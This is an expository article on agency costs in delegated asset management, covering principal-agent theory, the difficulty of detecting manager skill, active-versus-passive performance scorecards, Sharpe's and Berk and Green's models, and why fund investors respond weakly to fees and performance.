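# Agency costs and empirical failures in delegated asset management

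## What asset managers are hired to do and what agency costs are

In delegated asset management, a client sets aims and limits for investing their money, and a manager chooses what to buy and sell within those limits without asking about each trade. Economists call the client the principal and the manager the agent. The manager's authority is usually called a discretionary mandate. Pension plans, mutual funds, hedge funds and private equity funds all depend on such mandates.

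Delegating lets savers benefit from specialization, since most have neither the time nor the training to study companies, and one research team can serve thousands of them. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organizations that separate decision-making from risk-bearing, including financial mutuals, survive partly because of specialization and partly because they keep proposing and carrying out decisions separate from approving and checking them. They need this safeguard because savers bear the gains and losses from choices made by someone whose pay depends on other things.

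US-registered funds held $45.1 trillion at the end of 2025, mostly for nearly 130 million retail investors, according to *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026) by the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade association of US funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, gives a lower figure of $37.7 trillion for the same month in its *Registered Fund Statistics*. Most of the gap is probably money market funds, which report on a different form and make up 17 percent of ICI's total. ICI (2026) puts regulated funds worldwide at $88.0 trillion.

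Managers have little discretion over some of this money. Index funds, which copy a published list of securities, held 52 percent of the $36.6 trillion in US long-term funds at the end of 2025, up from 19 percent of a much smaller total in 2010. The other $17.6 trillion or so was in funds whose managers choose the investments. Private funds, which mostly take money from institutions and wealthy individuals, held another $16.7 trillion in net assets in mid-2025, including $7.3 trillion in private equity funds and $5.7 trillion in hedge funds, according to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026).

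### One saver's money in three funds

Take a schoolteacher in the United States. Part of her pay goes each month into a mutual fund that she chose for her retirement account. Her state's pension plan also invests for her, and its trustees have put some of the money into a hedge fund and some into a private equity fund. (This is an ordinary situation: state and municipal pension plans own about $2.1 trillion of the private funds that the SEC staff count.)

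The mutual fund pools her money with that of other shareholders. A management company decides what to buy, within the limits in the prospectus, and a board of directors approves the company's contract. The fund's net asset value is the market value of what it owns, less its debts, divided by the number of shares, and she can buy or sell at that price on any business day. She can see the price, the stated fees, and periodic lists of holdings, but not the trades between those lists, how the company divides good opportunities among its funds, or how hard anyone worked.

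She never gets a bill either, because the fund takes its costs out of its assets. The expense ratio gives these costs as a yearly percentage of the assets. According to ICI's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026), the ratio covers portfolio management, administration, accounting, shareholder services, and a distribution charge called a 12b-1 fee, most of which goes to the people who sell the fund. A broker may also collect a sales load, a commission due at purchase, at sale, or in installments over time.

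Li (2026), in *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025*, found that the average equity mutual fund investor paid 0.40 percent of assets in fund expenses in 2025, down from 1.04 percent in 1996. These averages weight each fund by its assets. Weighting all funds equally gives 1.08 percent for 2025, with a tenth of equity funds at or below 0.51 percent and another tenth at or above 1.84 percent. Actively managed equity funds averaged 0.64 percent weighted by assets, and index equity funds 0.05 percent. The Investment Company Institute, which published these figures, represents the fund industry, but the research firm Morningstar has similar numbers. Its *US Fund Fee Study 2026* (2026) found that active US equity funds cost 0.58 percent weighted by assets and 1.00 percent weighted equally.

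The long fall in expense ratios overstates what savers have gained. In 2000, 46 percent of sales of long-term mutual funds went to share classes with neither a load nor a 12b-1 fee; by 2025, 92 percent did. As Li explains, many of these buyers now pay an adviser directly, as a percentage of their assets, and the expense ratio doesn't include that payment. Some of the decline is money saved, but some of it comes from savers paying for the same advice separately.

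A hedge fund works under looser limits. Its manager may borrow, bet on falling prices and trade derivatives. The manager usually collects a percentage of assets plus a performance fee, traditionally 2 percent and 20 percent, though many funds charge less. Suppose the pension plan has $10 million in a fund with the traditional terms, and the stake gains 10 percent before fees. The manager takes a $200,000 management fee and 20 percent of the remaining $800,000 gain, for a total of $360,000 out of a $1 million profit. After a loss, the manager normally earns no new performance fee until the stake passes its highest past value, the high-water mark. The manager does not pay anything back when the stake falls, which affects how much risk the manager will want to take. The trustees get periodic statements and audited yearly accounts but seldom a full list of positions, and they can withdraw only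 on set dates after giving notice.

In a private equity fund, the trustees promise money for around ten years. The manager calls it in, buys whole companies, and later sells them. In the early years, the management fee is typically based on the amount promised, whether or not the manager has invested it. The manager also keeps a share of the profits, commonly 20 percent once investors have earned a minimum return. Until a company is sold, its value is largely the manager's own estimate. In the SEC staff's figures, about 86 percent of the assets that private equity funds classified were in "Level 3", the accounting class for assets whose valuation depends on inputs that can't be observed in a market, compared with 16 percent for hedge funds. The trustees can't withdraw their money daily, so their main sanction is to refuse to invest in the manager's next fund.

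All three managers earn more when they manage more money. Fund flows, the money that investors add or withdraw, therefore matter to a manager separately from returns. US mutual funds as a group had net outflows of $552 billion in 2025, or 1.9 percent of their assets at the start of the year, according to ICI's *US Mutual Funds* (2026). Hedge funds took in $115.8 billion of new money that year and made $527.0 billion of investment gains, for total growth of $642.8 billion, according to *Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital Surges Past Historic $5 Trillion Milestone*, a release from HFR, a firm that tracks the sector. Managers who charge a percentage fee earn it on both the new money and the gains, although only the gains made existing clients richer.

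### Agency costs

The standard account of what can go wrong comes from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a paper about what happens when the owners of a company hire managers to run it. The paper defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority to the agent". If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding, and the residual loss.

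Jensen and Meckling used "monitoring" to cover not only observing the agent but every effort to control the agent's behavior, such as budget limits, operating rules and the design of pay. The teacher's pension plan monitors its managers by hiring a consultant to vet them, having staff read their reports, and setting position limits in the contract. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, as when a hedge fund manager hires an outside auditor or accepts a restriction before any client demands it. Residual loss is the money the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the principal best.

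This definition excludes the ordinary price of the work. A fee that pays for research the client wanted is a cost of investing, and it becomes an agency cost only to the extent that the manager can charge it because the client cannot judge or control the service. A positive agency cost also does not prove that a better outcome was possible. Securing perfect loyalty costs money, so a sensible principal stops monitoring when another dollar spent on it would save less than a dollar. For this reason, Jensen and Meckling called a manager's failure to maximize value "perfectly consistent with efficiency."

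The residual loss is the hardest part of agency costs to measure because it compares what the agent did with the best decision for the client, which nobody observes. Researchers must substitute something observable, such as a cheap index fund or the same manager's conduct under different pay. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether these substitutes are fair.

Clients face problems of both hidden action (moral hazard) and hidden skill (adverse selection). Hidden action is what the manager does after the client signs, such as skimping on research, trading too much, or giving the best trades to a favored account. Hidden skill is the manager's ability, which the client did not know when hiring and the manager may not know either. Both problems show up as disappointing returns, which makes them hard to tell apart, but they need different remedies. Monitoring and better pay terms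 can change how a manager acts but cannot turn a poor stock-picker into a good one, so a client facing hidden skill has to screen candidates or hire provisionally and learn from the results.

### Why returns say so little about a manager

To judge a return, the client needs to compare it with a benchmark, an index or portfolio that represents what the money would have earned without the manager's choices. Alpha is the return above what the benchmark, or the portfolio's exposure to risk, would have earned, and it can be gross (before fees) or net (after fees). Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's, so it measures how much the two typically differ in a year.

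Now suppose a manager really does add 1 percent a year, with a tracking error of 5 percent. In a typical year the noise is five times the signal. Averaging over more years shrinks the noise, but only with the square root of their number, which gives the approximation

t ≈ (alpha / tracking error) × √(years observed).

The t-statistic is the estimated alpha divided by its standard error, which is the tracking error divided by √(years). By convention, a value of about 2 counts as evidence of something other than chance. Here alpha divided by tracking error is 0.2, so √(years) must be 10 to reach a t-statistic of 2, and the client needs 100 years of returns.

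| True alpha per year | Tracking error | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | about 11 |
| 2% | 5% | 25 |
| 1% | 2% | 16 |
| 1% | 5% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 400 |

Even 100 years may not be enough. The expected t-statistic is then 2, so the skilled manager has only an even chance of reaching that threshold. For an 80 percent chance, the client would have to wait about 200 years. Monthly returns do not shorten the wait, because dividing the year into twelve parts reduces the alpha in each part proportionally more than the noise, and the extra observations only make up the difference. The formula also assumes that the manager's skill never changes and that the benchmark is right. A manager who holds small companies and reports against a large-company index will show alpha whenever small companies do well.

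Selecting managers on past performance makes it even harder to tell skill from luck. Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will have a t-statistic above 2 by chance, and a client who chooses from the top of a league table is likely to come across them.

By the same arithmetic, it would take 400 years of returns to expose a single disloyal manager whose careless trading quietly costs clients half a percent a year. Researchers can detect such losses sooner by pooling funds. With 400 such funds and independent errors, one year would be enough in principle. In practice, funds own many of the same shares, so their errors move together and studies need longer samples. Researchers also examine holdings, trade dates and fee schedules, where a pattern can show up with much less noise than in returns.

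Fees are the exception to this uncertainty. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 for 30 years into a portfolio that earns 6 percent a year before fees. It grows to about $566,000 at the average index-fund fee of 0.05 percent, and to about $479,000 at the average active-fund fee of 0.64 percent. The active manager may or may not earn back the $87,000 difference.

### Telling an agency failure from something else

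A loyal manager can still produce a bad result. The cause may be bad luck or low skill, or the result may be a consequence of something the client wanted and understood. Each explanation requires different evidence.

Luck is the easiest cause for a researcher to rule out. It should average out over many managers and years, so a loss that persists in a large sample needs another explanation. A client with only one manager can rarely run this test.

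Self-interested conduct benefits the manager and changes with the reward, which distinguishes it from incompetence. An unskilled manager gains nothing from mistakes and has no reason to make them on particular dates. If managers buy more of the shares they already own on the last afternoon of a quarter, when the price sets their reported return, and stop the next morning, low skill is a poor explanation. The distinction is less clear when an unskilled manager charges for skill. A manager who honestly believes they have skill is not disloyal, but one who knows they don't is hiding a fact that the client would want to know.

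The client's consent also matters. ICI found that 68 percent of households with mutual funds outside workplace plans own some through an investment professional, and many of them may be content to pay for planning, or for somebody to call when markets fall. Consent depends on whether the client had the relevant facts before paying, in a form she could use, and would still have agreed. A sentence deep in a prospectus is weak evidence of that. Jensen and Meckling's point about efficiency also applies here. If no contract or check could have prevented a loss for less than the loss itself, the loss is an agency cost but hardly a failure.

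Index funds show how hard these tests are to meet. In Li's figures, a tenth of index equity mutual funds charge 0.04 percent or less and another tenth charge 1.49 percent or more, for what looks like nearly the same mechanical service. The gap may not be an agency cost, because some of the expensive funds may follow indexes that cost more to track, and some of the fee may pay for a broker's advice. Very little money is in these funds, since the asset-weighted average fee is 0.05 percent. A convincing case for an agency cost would need two funds with the same index and services, a broker who earned more by selling the expensive one, and a buyer who did not know about the other.

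## Why active funds trail their benchmarks after fees

It is hard to judge a manager from one fund's record, so economists have pooled the records of many funds since the 1960s. Michael Jensen's *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945–1964* (1968) compared 115 US funds with portfolios that carried the same market risk and found that the funds trailed by about 1.1 percent a year on average after expenses. Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) followed 1,892 stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that closed. Poor funds close more often than good ones, so a sample of survivors overstates managers' average performance. Funds that did well one year tended to do well the next, but Carhart traced nearly all of this to differences in expenses and in the kinds of stocks the funds held. Only the worst funds kept doing worse than those differences could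 explain.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) treated all active US stock funds from 1984 to 2006 as one portfolio. That portfolio closely resembled the whole market, and its investors trailed the market by about what they paid in costs, roughly 1 percent a year.

The average could hide a minority of skilled managers. Luck alone spreads out funds' results, even over decades, so Fama and French simulated returns for funds with no true alpha and compared them with actual returns. As Cochrane explains in his notes on their paper, a wider spread than chance would produce is evidence that managers differ in ability. Few funds seemed good enough to cover their costs. When Fama and French added expense ratios back to returns, however, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than they would have by luck alone.

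Researchers still disagree about how many managers are skilled. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) found that Fama and French's test can miss funds with large true alphas, while an earlier test by Kosowski and colleagues (2006) too often finds skill when there is none.

### The current scorecards

S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes a scorecard called SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active). It licenses its indexes to passive funds, so it has an interest in the results. The newest edition, *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), reports that 67 percent of active US large-cap funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79 percent in 2025. Six months is a very short period, and only 38 percent of emerging-market funds trailed in that time. *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty)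 is more useful because its ten-year figures, which run to the end of 2025, separate the effect of fees from other causes of underperformance.

| Share trailing the benchmark over ten years | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Equity mutual funds | 71% | 87% |
| Equity accounts of institutions | 72% | 80% |
| Bond mutual funds | 38% | 73% |
| Bond accounts of institutions | 42% | 50% |

Most equity managers trailed their benchmarks even before fees, so fees alone can't explain their underperformance. Most bond mutual funds beat their benchmarks before fees but trailed them afterwards. Their managers seem to have had skill and kept the gains as fees, but some of the outperformance before fees was probably a reward for risk, since active bond funds tend to take more credit risk than index funds, according to Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026). The institutional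 figures also rely on returns that managers choose to report.

Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that, by SPIVA's count, 95.0 percent of US domestic equity funds trailed the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small companies, over twenty years. Only 47.3 percent of the funds survived the period, and Ganti (2026) explains in *Measuring the Managers* that the scorecard counts every merged or liquidated fund as an underperformer. This rule cannot account for the whole result, because if 5.0 percent of the original funds survived and beat the index, only about one survivor in nine beat it.

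Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley argue in a draft paper of May 2026 that the SPIVA scorecard understates the performance of active funds. *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes three changes they made to the method: they used the actual returns of defunct funds up to their closure, weighted funds by assets, and compared them with passive funds that people could buy. With these changes, 43 percent of the assets in domestic equity funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, compared with 15 percent of funds in SPIVA, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026). The association represents investment advisers, and its Active Managers Council supported the study.

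The share of funds that beat their benchmarks matters to a saver who picks a fund at random, while the share of assets in those funds better reflects how clients' money fared. Neither measures the size of the gains or losses. Even by the more favorable measure, most of the money in active domestic equity funds trailed its benchmark.

Morningstar's barometer helps to settle this because it reports both success rates and asset-weighted returns. It covers about 9,200 funds with $29 trillion in assets and compares active funds with the average of real passive funds in the same category, after fees. Over the ten years to June 2026, only 25 percent of active funds survived and beat that average, including 13 percent of US large-cap funds and 45 percent of bond funds. The asset-weighted returns include closed funds for as long as they existed. This measure meets all three of the critics' objections,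 and over the same decade active large-growth funds still trailed passive ones by 2.0 percentage points a year, while large-blend funds trailed by 1.3 and large-value funds tied.

### The arithmetic of active management

William Sharpe, in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), explained the average shortfall without any theory of how managers behave. Suppose passive investors own a share p of the market and active investors own the rest. Then, before costs,

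market return = p × passive return + (1 − p) × active return.

Passive investors hold every stock in proportion to its market value, so they earn the market return before costs. Passive and active investors together make up the market, so active investors as a group must also earn the market return before costs. Active investors pay more, so as a group they must earn less than passive investors after costs. If the market returns 8 percent, investors paying Li's average fees keep 7.95 percent in index funds and 7.36 percent in active ones.

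"Active" here means everyone who is not passive, including hedge funds and individual traders. Mutual funds as a group could therefore still beat the market at the expense of other active investors. French (2008), in *The Cost of Active Investing*, thought this source of gains was shrinking, because individuals' direct holdings fell from 47.9 percent of US shares in 1980 to 21.5 percent in 2007. Fama and French's finding that active funds collectively resemble the market is evidence that the funds were not gaining much from other investors.

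The arithmetic applies to dollars, so it cannot explain why 95 percent of funds would trail. The share of funds that trail depends on how performance varies with fund size. In 2025, according to Ganti, large-cap core funds returned an average of 19.7 percent when weighted by assets, but 14.3 percent when weighted equally. With a gap that large, most funds can perform badly even if most of the money is invested in funds that perform much better.

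French estimated the total cost of active investing in US stocks by adding up fund fees, institutions' management costs, hedge fund fees and trading costs, then subtracting what everyone would have paid to invest passively. From 1980 to 2006, the difference averaged 0.67 percent of the market's value a year. The total hardly changed, although trading costs fell from 0.55 to 0.21 percent of the market's value and spending on mutual funds rose from 0.11 to 0.32 percent. An average investor who switched to a passive portfolio would have gained the 0.67 percent. (French was also head of investment policy at Dimensional Fund Advisors, a money manager, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Pay to Play*.) Some of this spending benefits society, because active investors' research makes prices more accurate. Each investor pays the full cost of their own research but gets only a small part of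 the benefit, so French saw no reason to expect the total spent to be right, rather than too high or too low.

Lasse Pedersen objected in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) that Sharpe assumed passive investors never trade, but real ones must. Companies issue shares, buy them back, and go public, so an index fund has to trade to keep holding the market. Active investors can take the other side of these trades at favorable prices, so as a group they can beat passive investors before fees.

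Pedersen's logic is right, but it leaves open how much money passive investors transfer to active ones. Suppose passive investors own half the market, trade 5 percent of their holdings a year, and get prices 1 percent worse than they should. They lose 0.05 percent a year and active investors gain 0.05 percent, which narrows the gap between them by 0.10 percentage points. Li's average fees for active and passive funds differ by 0.59 points, so passive investors would have to get prices almost 6 percent worse on every trade to close the gap. On these assumptions, Sharpe's conclusion still holds for US stocks, though no longer as a mathematical certainty. It is weaker in bond markets, where borrowers constantly issue new debt.

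### Berk and Green's equilibrium

Sharpe's arithmetic explains why active funds as a group trail their benchmarks, but not why investors stay in them. It also seems odd that investors put so much money into last year's winners, since good performance rarely lasts. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, only 4.5 percent of top-half large-cap funds stayed in the top half over five years, fewer than the 6 percent or so expected by chance.

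Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that sensible investors and skilled managers could produce all of this. In their model, managers differ in ability, which nobody, including the manager, knows at first and everyone estimates from past returns. A strategy works less well as the fund grows, because large trades move prices against the fund and good ideas run out. Investors compete, adding money to any fund they expect to beat its benchmark after fees and withdrawing it from any fund they expect to trail.

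In a simple version, gross alpha starts at a on the first dollar and falls by b for each unit of fund size q. The fee is f. Investors stop adding money when expected net alpha reaches zero:

a − bq − f = 0, so q = (a − f) / b.

For example, a manager might charge a 1 percent fee and start with a gross alpha of 3 percent, which falls by 0.002 percentage points for each million dollars in the fund. The fund would then grow to (3 − 1) / 0.002 = 1,000 million dollars. At that size, gross alpha is 1 percent, the manager collects all of it as a fee of $10 million a year, and investors earn the benchmark return.

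| Investors' estimate of a | Fund size | Manager's yearly fee | Expected net alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500 million | $5 million | 0 |
| 3% | $1,000 million | $10 million | 0 |
| 4% | $1,500 million | $15 million | 0 |

The best manager earns three times as much as the worst, but their clients do equally well. When a company's shares are a bargain, their price rises until they no longer are. A mutual fund always sells its shares at net asset value, so the fund's size has to adjust instead of its price.

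Investors move money between funds as they learn about managers' ability. Suppose true ability varies across managers with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and yearly returns have a tracking error of 5 points. If a new fund beats expectations by 5 points in its first year, investors should raise their estimate of the manager's ability, a, by one-fifth of that, or 1 point, which brings in $500 million. The same surprise in the fund's tenth year should raise the estimate by only 0.36 points and bring in about $180 million. Investors are right to chase performance here, even though their own money removes any gain over the benchmark they could expect from doing so.

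Berk and Green offer an innocent explanation for why a manager might index part of an active fund. In the example, active trading creates the most value, $11.25 million, when the manager actively invests $750 million. The manager could charge 1.5 percent on that amount, or keep the 1 percent fee, accept $1,125 million and index the other $375 million. Either way, the manager earns $11.25 million and clients earn the benchmark return.

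Low net returns therefore do not prove that managers exploit investors, nor does fading performance prove that managers lack skill. In their working paper, Berk and Green (2002) fitted their model to data on flows and fund closures and concluded that about 80 percent of managers had enough skill to earn back their fees. But they left hidden actions and hidden information out of the model to see how much of the evidence it could explain without them, so a good fit does not rule out some agency costs.

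### How well the model fits

If skilled managers run larger funds, percentage alpha is a poor measure of skill. A fund with $10 billion and a gross alpha of 0.5 percent takes $50 million a year out of the market, while one with $100 million and a gross alpha of 5 percent takes $5 million. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, therefore multiplied gross alpha by fund size to get value added in dollars. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year. Differences in value added between managers lasted as long as ten years and appeared mostly in fund size rather than gross alpha. Managers who earned more also later added more value.

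This is good evidence that investors recognize some skill and reward it. It is much weaker evidence on whether clients get a fair deal, because value added includes what the manager keeps. A fund can add $10 million of value, charge $15 million and leave its clients $5 million behind the benchmark.

The evidence on scale is mixed. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2004), in *Does Fund Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, found that returns fell as funds grew, especially among funds holding small, hard-to-trade stocks. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, found strong evidence that funds do worse as the active industry grows, but their least biased estimates were too imprecise to show whether a fund's own size affects its returns. Comparing large funds with small ones would not answer that question, because in the model large funds have better managers.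 The model predicts that large and small funds earn equal net returns, but Morningstar found that the average dollar in active funds beat the average active fund in 16 of 20 categories over ten years, so too much money has stayed in the smaller and weaker funds.

Fees offer another test. If the manager in the example raises the fee from 1 to 1.5 percent, investors should withdraw money until the fund shrinks to $750 million and net alpha returns to zero. For any given level of skill, expensive funds should therefore be smaller but no worse for their clients. In Morningstar's data, however, 33 percent of the cheapest fifth of active funds survived and beat their passive peers over ten years, compared with 20 percent of the most expensive fifth. Clients of expensive funds evidently do not leave fast enough, and other research has found that many fund buyers give little attention to fees.

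Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model also contains an error. A fund changes size when its investments gain or lose value as well as when clients move money, and he says the model accounts incorrectly for how these gains and losses push a fund away from its best size. In his alternative, managers claim they can predict returns from public information, and investors gradually learn whether the claim is true, partly by comparing each manager with rivals. He shows that this can also produce the fees and flows seen in practice. If he is right, the fact that money follows performance is weaker evidence for Berk and Green's mechanism than it appeared, because a different mechanism would produce the same pattern.

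The greatest difficulty is that net alpha is below zero. Competition among investors explains why it would not be positive, but should also keep it from being negative. If the fund in the example grew to $1.5 billion, its gross alpha would be zero and clients would lose the 1 percent fee, or $15 million a year. They should then withdraw $500 million, which would bring net alpha back to zero. A manager whose a is less than the fee should have no clients.

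Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated that 75 percent of funds had a net alpha of zero, as Berk and Green's model predicts. But they found almost no funds with positive net alpha by 2006, which implies that close to a quarter had negative net alpha and that their clients would have done better elsewhere.

Slow learning cannot easily reconcile Berk and Green's model with negative average net alpha. Identifying a bad manager takes decades, so money will stay in bad funds for a long time. But Berk and Green assume that investors start with accurate beliefs about how skill varies across managers. Overestimates of some managers should then cancel out underestimates of others, leaving an average net alpha of zero. A more promising defense of the model is that the benchmark was not available to investors. In the 1950s, the investors in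 Jensen's sample had no index fund to buy, so trailing a costless index by a little may have been the best they could do. This defense fails for the past decade, because Morningstar compares active funds with passive funds that anyone could have bought.

### Paying for trust

Clients might also be paying to feel safer, a benefit that returns do not measure. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, in *Money Doctors* (2015), compared money managers to doctors, whom patients choose largely on trust. In their model, an investment feels less risky when a trusted manager makes it. Managers compete on fees, but fees do not fall to cost, because clients would feel less safe with a cheaper manager they trusted less. Clients still prefer managers to investing alone, even though managers on average trail the market after fees.

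A schoolteacher might keep $100,000 in a bank account at 3 percent because the stock market frightens her. If a manager she trusts charges 1 percent to put it into stocks with an expected return of 7 percent, she can expect to earn $6,000 a year after the fee. That is $1,000 less than the index's expected return, but twice the $3,000 she would earn on her own.

This explanation accounts for negative net alpha without assuming that clients don't know what they pay. The relationship can still harm them, however. Gennaioli and colleagues also found that when clients hold mistaken beliefs, such as excitement about a fashionable industry, trust leads managers to pander to those beliefs. If the teacher thinks that the 1 percent buys returns above the index, her comfort depends partly on a mistake that her manager has no reason to correct.

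An adviser can reassure a client during a market crash while keeping her in an index fund that costs 0.05 percent, and the trust model does not explain why so many clients buy reassurance and stock-picking together at a higher price. The model fits institutions even less well. Over ten years, 80 percent of their equity accounts trailed their benchmarks after fees, and although pension trustees may also want reassurance, they have staff and consultants who know what an index fund costs.

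## Why fund investors discipline managers weakly

Mutual fund investors seldom negotiate fees or vote a manager out, but they can leave on any business day at net asset value. Fama and Jensen compared a withdrawal to a partial takeover because it takes assets out of the manager's control. A company that charges 1 percent also loses $3 million a year in fees if clients withdraw $300 million. If clients reliably left managers who performed badly or charged too much, managers would have a strong reason to perform well and keep fees reasonable, even though clients can't watch them work.

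To discipline a manager, clients must notice that they are getting a bad deal, find a better fund, and move their money, which many of them don't do.

### How money follows performance

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, studied 690 US stock funds from 1971 to 1990. They measured a fund's yearly flow as the growth that its return did not account for:

flow = (ending assets − starting assets × (1 + return)) / starting assets.

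A fund that starts with $100 million, earns 10 percent and ends with $125 million has a flow of 15 percent. Sirri and Tufano ranked each fund's return against the returns of funds with the same objective, then estimated how its rank affected its flow in the following year.

In the top fifth of the rankings, a climb of five percentiles, such as from the 85th to the 90th, came with 8.4 percentage points more flow. Elsewhere the same climb came with at most 1.4 points more, and in the bottom fifth there was almost no relation at all. By comparison, a fee one percentage point higher came with flows 2.9 points lower. On these estimates, a manager near the top could attract about as much money by climbing five percentiles as by cutting fees by almost three percentage points, which few funds could afford. (Strong rewards for winning and weak penalties for losing also give managers a reason to gamble.)

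Sirri and Tufano pointed out that clients acting on the research of the time would have responded at least as strongly to bad performance as to good. Carhart found that poor performance is the kind most likely to persist.

Later research suggests that investors may withdraw money from poor performers about as readily as they add it to good ones. Percentage flows can exaggerate what happens at small funds, since $10 million is a 50 percent inflow to a $20 million fund but only 1 percent to a $1 billion fund. Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual Fund Risk and Market Share-Adjusted Fund Flows*, instead measured changes in each fund's share of the market and found a nearly linear relation between performance and flows. Sirri and Tufano's data also left out funds that closed before 1987, which may have hidden some withdrawals from the worst funds. If Spiegel and Zhang are right, the case for weak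 discipline rests more heavily on the evidence about fees.

Ivković and Weisbenner (2009), in *Individual Investor Mutual-Fund Flows*, studied individuals' purchases and sales separately. New money went to funds that had outperformed their peers, but withdrawals depended on whether the fund had made or lost money. Taxes help explain this, because investors can owe tax when they sell at a gain and can reduce their taxes when they sell at a loss. So a fund that gains 14 percent when the market gains 20 may keep its clients, while one that loses 5 percent when the market loses 10 may lose them. Each client may have good tax reasons for acting this way, but managers then lose clients more because markets fall than because they manage badly.

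### Marketing and star ratings

Choosing a fund takes effort. Sirri and Tufano compared it to buying a car. In 1994 a car cost about as much as the average fund account held, and people also choose cars partly by brand, advertising and reviews. Funds from larger companies and funds with more press coverage grew faster. Sirri and Tufano took high fees as a sign of heavy marketing, and top performance attracted the most money at funds that charged them. *Marketing Mutual Funds* (2017) estimates a model of fund competition and finds that marketing matters as much for a fund's size as its performance and fees do. In the model, limiting marketing spending moves money into index funds and lowers the fees of active funds.

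Many investors also rely on Morningstar's ratings, which give funds one to five stars for their past returns after costs, adjusted for risk. In *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, Ben-David, Li, Rossi and Song (2022) found that these ratings explained flows of money into and out of funds better than alpha (returns after allowing for market risk), and that recent returns were the next most important signal. They were testing the view, which some economists had inferred from flows, that investors judge managers by alpha.

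Ratings and returns usually move together, so the flow of money into highly rated funds does not by itself show that the stars attract it. But Morningstar changed its method in June 2002. Until then it had compared stock funds of all styles with one another, so when small-company stocks did well, many small-company funds earned five stars. Afterwards it compared funds only with others of the same style. *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations* (2022) found that investors promptly put less money into whichever style had been doing best. This is strong evidence that investors follow the stars themselves.

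Morningstar's star ratings save investors research, and they give low-cost funds some advantage because they use returns after costs. But the ratings summarize past returns, which are weak evidence of a manager's skill.

### The charges that investors miss

Suppose a saver puts $100,000 into a fund that earns 6 percent a year before fees and charges 1.1 percent, while an identical fund charges 0.1 percent. The higher fee costs her about $1,000 in the first year, which is easy to miss when stock prices can move the fund's value by $15,000 in either direction. After 30 years she has $420,000, about a quarter less than the $558,000 she would have had in the cheaper fund.

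Investors respond to some fees more than others. Barber, Odean and Zheng (2005), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, studied three decades of flows and found that funds with higher front-end loads, which investors pay at purchase, attracted less money. They found no such relation for operating expenses, which a fund deducts gradually from its assets. According to the University of Michigan, where Zheng taught, load funds' share of mutual fund assets fell from 91 percent in 1962 to 35 percent in 1999, while their operating expenses rose by more than 60 percent.

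Investors did respond somewhat to operating expenses. Barber and colleagues found that expenses other than marketing reduced flows into funds, and Ivković and Weisbenner found that investors' decisions to sell responded to expense ratios. Part of a fund's operating expenses pays for marketing, which hides the effect of the fee by bringing in new clients. When marketing succeeds, existing clients are paying to recruit others, which does little for their own returns.

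S&P 500 index funds all try to hold the same stocks, so better management can't explain why their fees differ. Hortaçsu and Syverson (2004), in *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that in 2000 the most expensive of these funds cost investors 2.68 percent a year and the cheapest 0.095 percent. They showed that even modest search costs could sustain such a spread. When comparing funds takes effort, some buyers take the first acceptable one, and an expensive fund can survive on those buyers alone.

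The fund industry replied that its customers also pay for advice and service. *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) tested this explanation with 730 Harvard staff, Wharton MBA students and college students. Each divided a hypothetical $10,000 among four real S&P 500 funds, and payments depended on how the chosen funds later performed. The fund companies provided no service to the participants, so the best choice was to put everything into the cheapest fund. Everyone received the funds' prospectuses, and some also received a one-page list of the fees in dollars.

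| Average fees on $10,000 | Cheapest fund | Random choice | Prospectuses only | With fee sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard staff | $255 | $431 | $456 | $432 |
| MBA students | $309 | $443 | $421 | $366 |
| College students | $309 | $443 | $431 | $410 |

(The staff fees cover one month and the student fees one year, but most of the cost in both cases is the load.)

With only the prospectuses, the staff did worse than if they had chosen at random, although each could gain about $94 by choosing the cheapest fund instead of the most expensive. Even with the fee sheet, 81 percent of the MBA students and 90 percent of the others failed to minimize fees, so the difficulty of finding fees explains only part of the problem. Many participants were drawn to the long-run returns in the prospectuses, which differed mainly because the funds had started on different dates.

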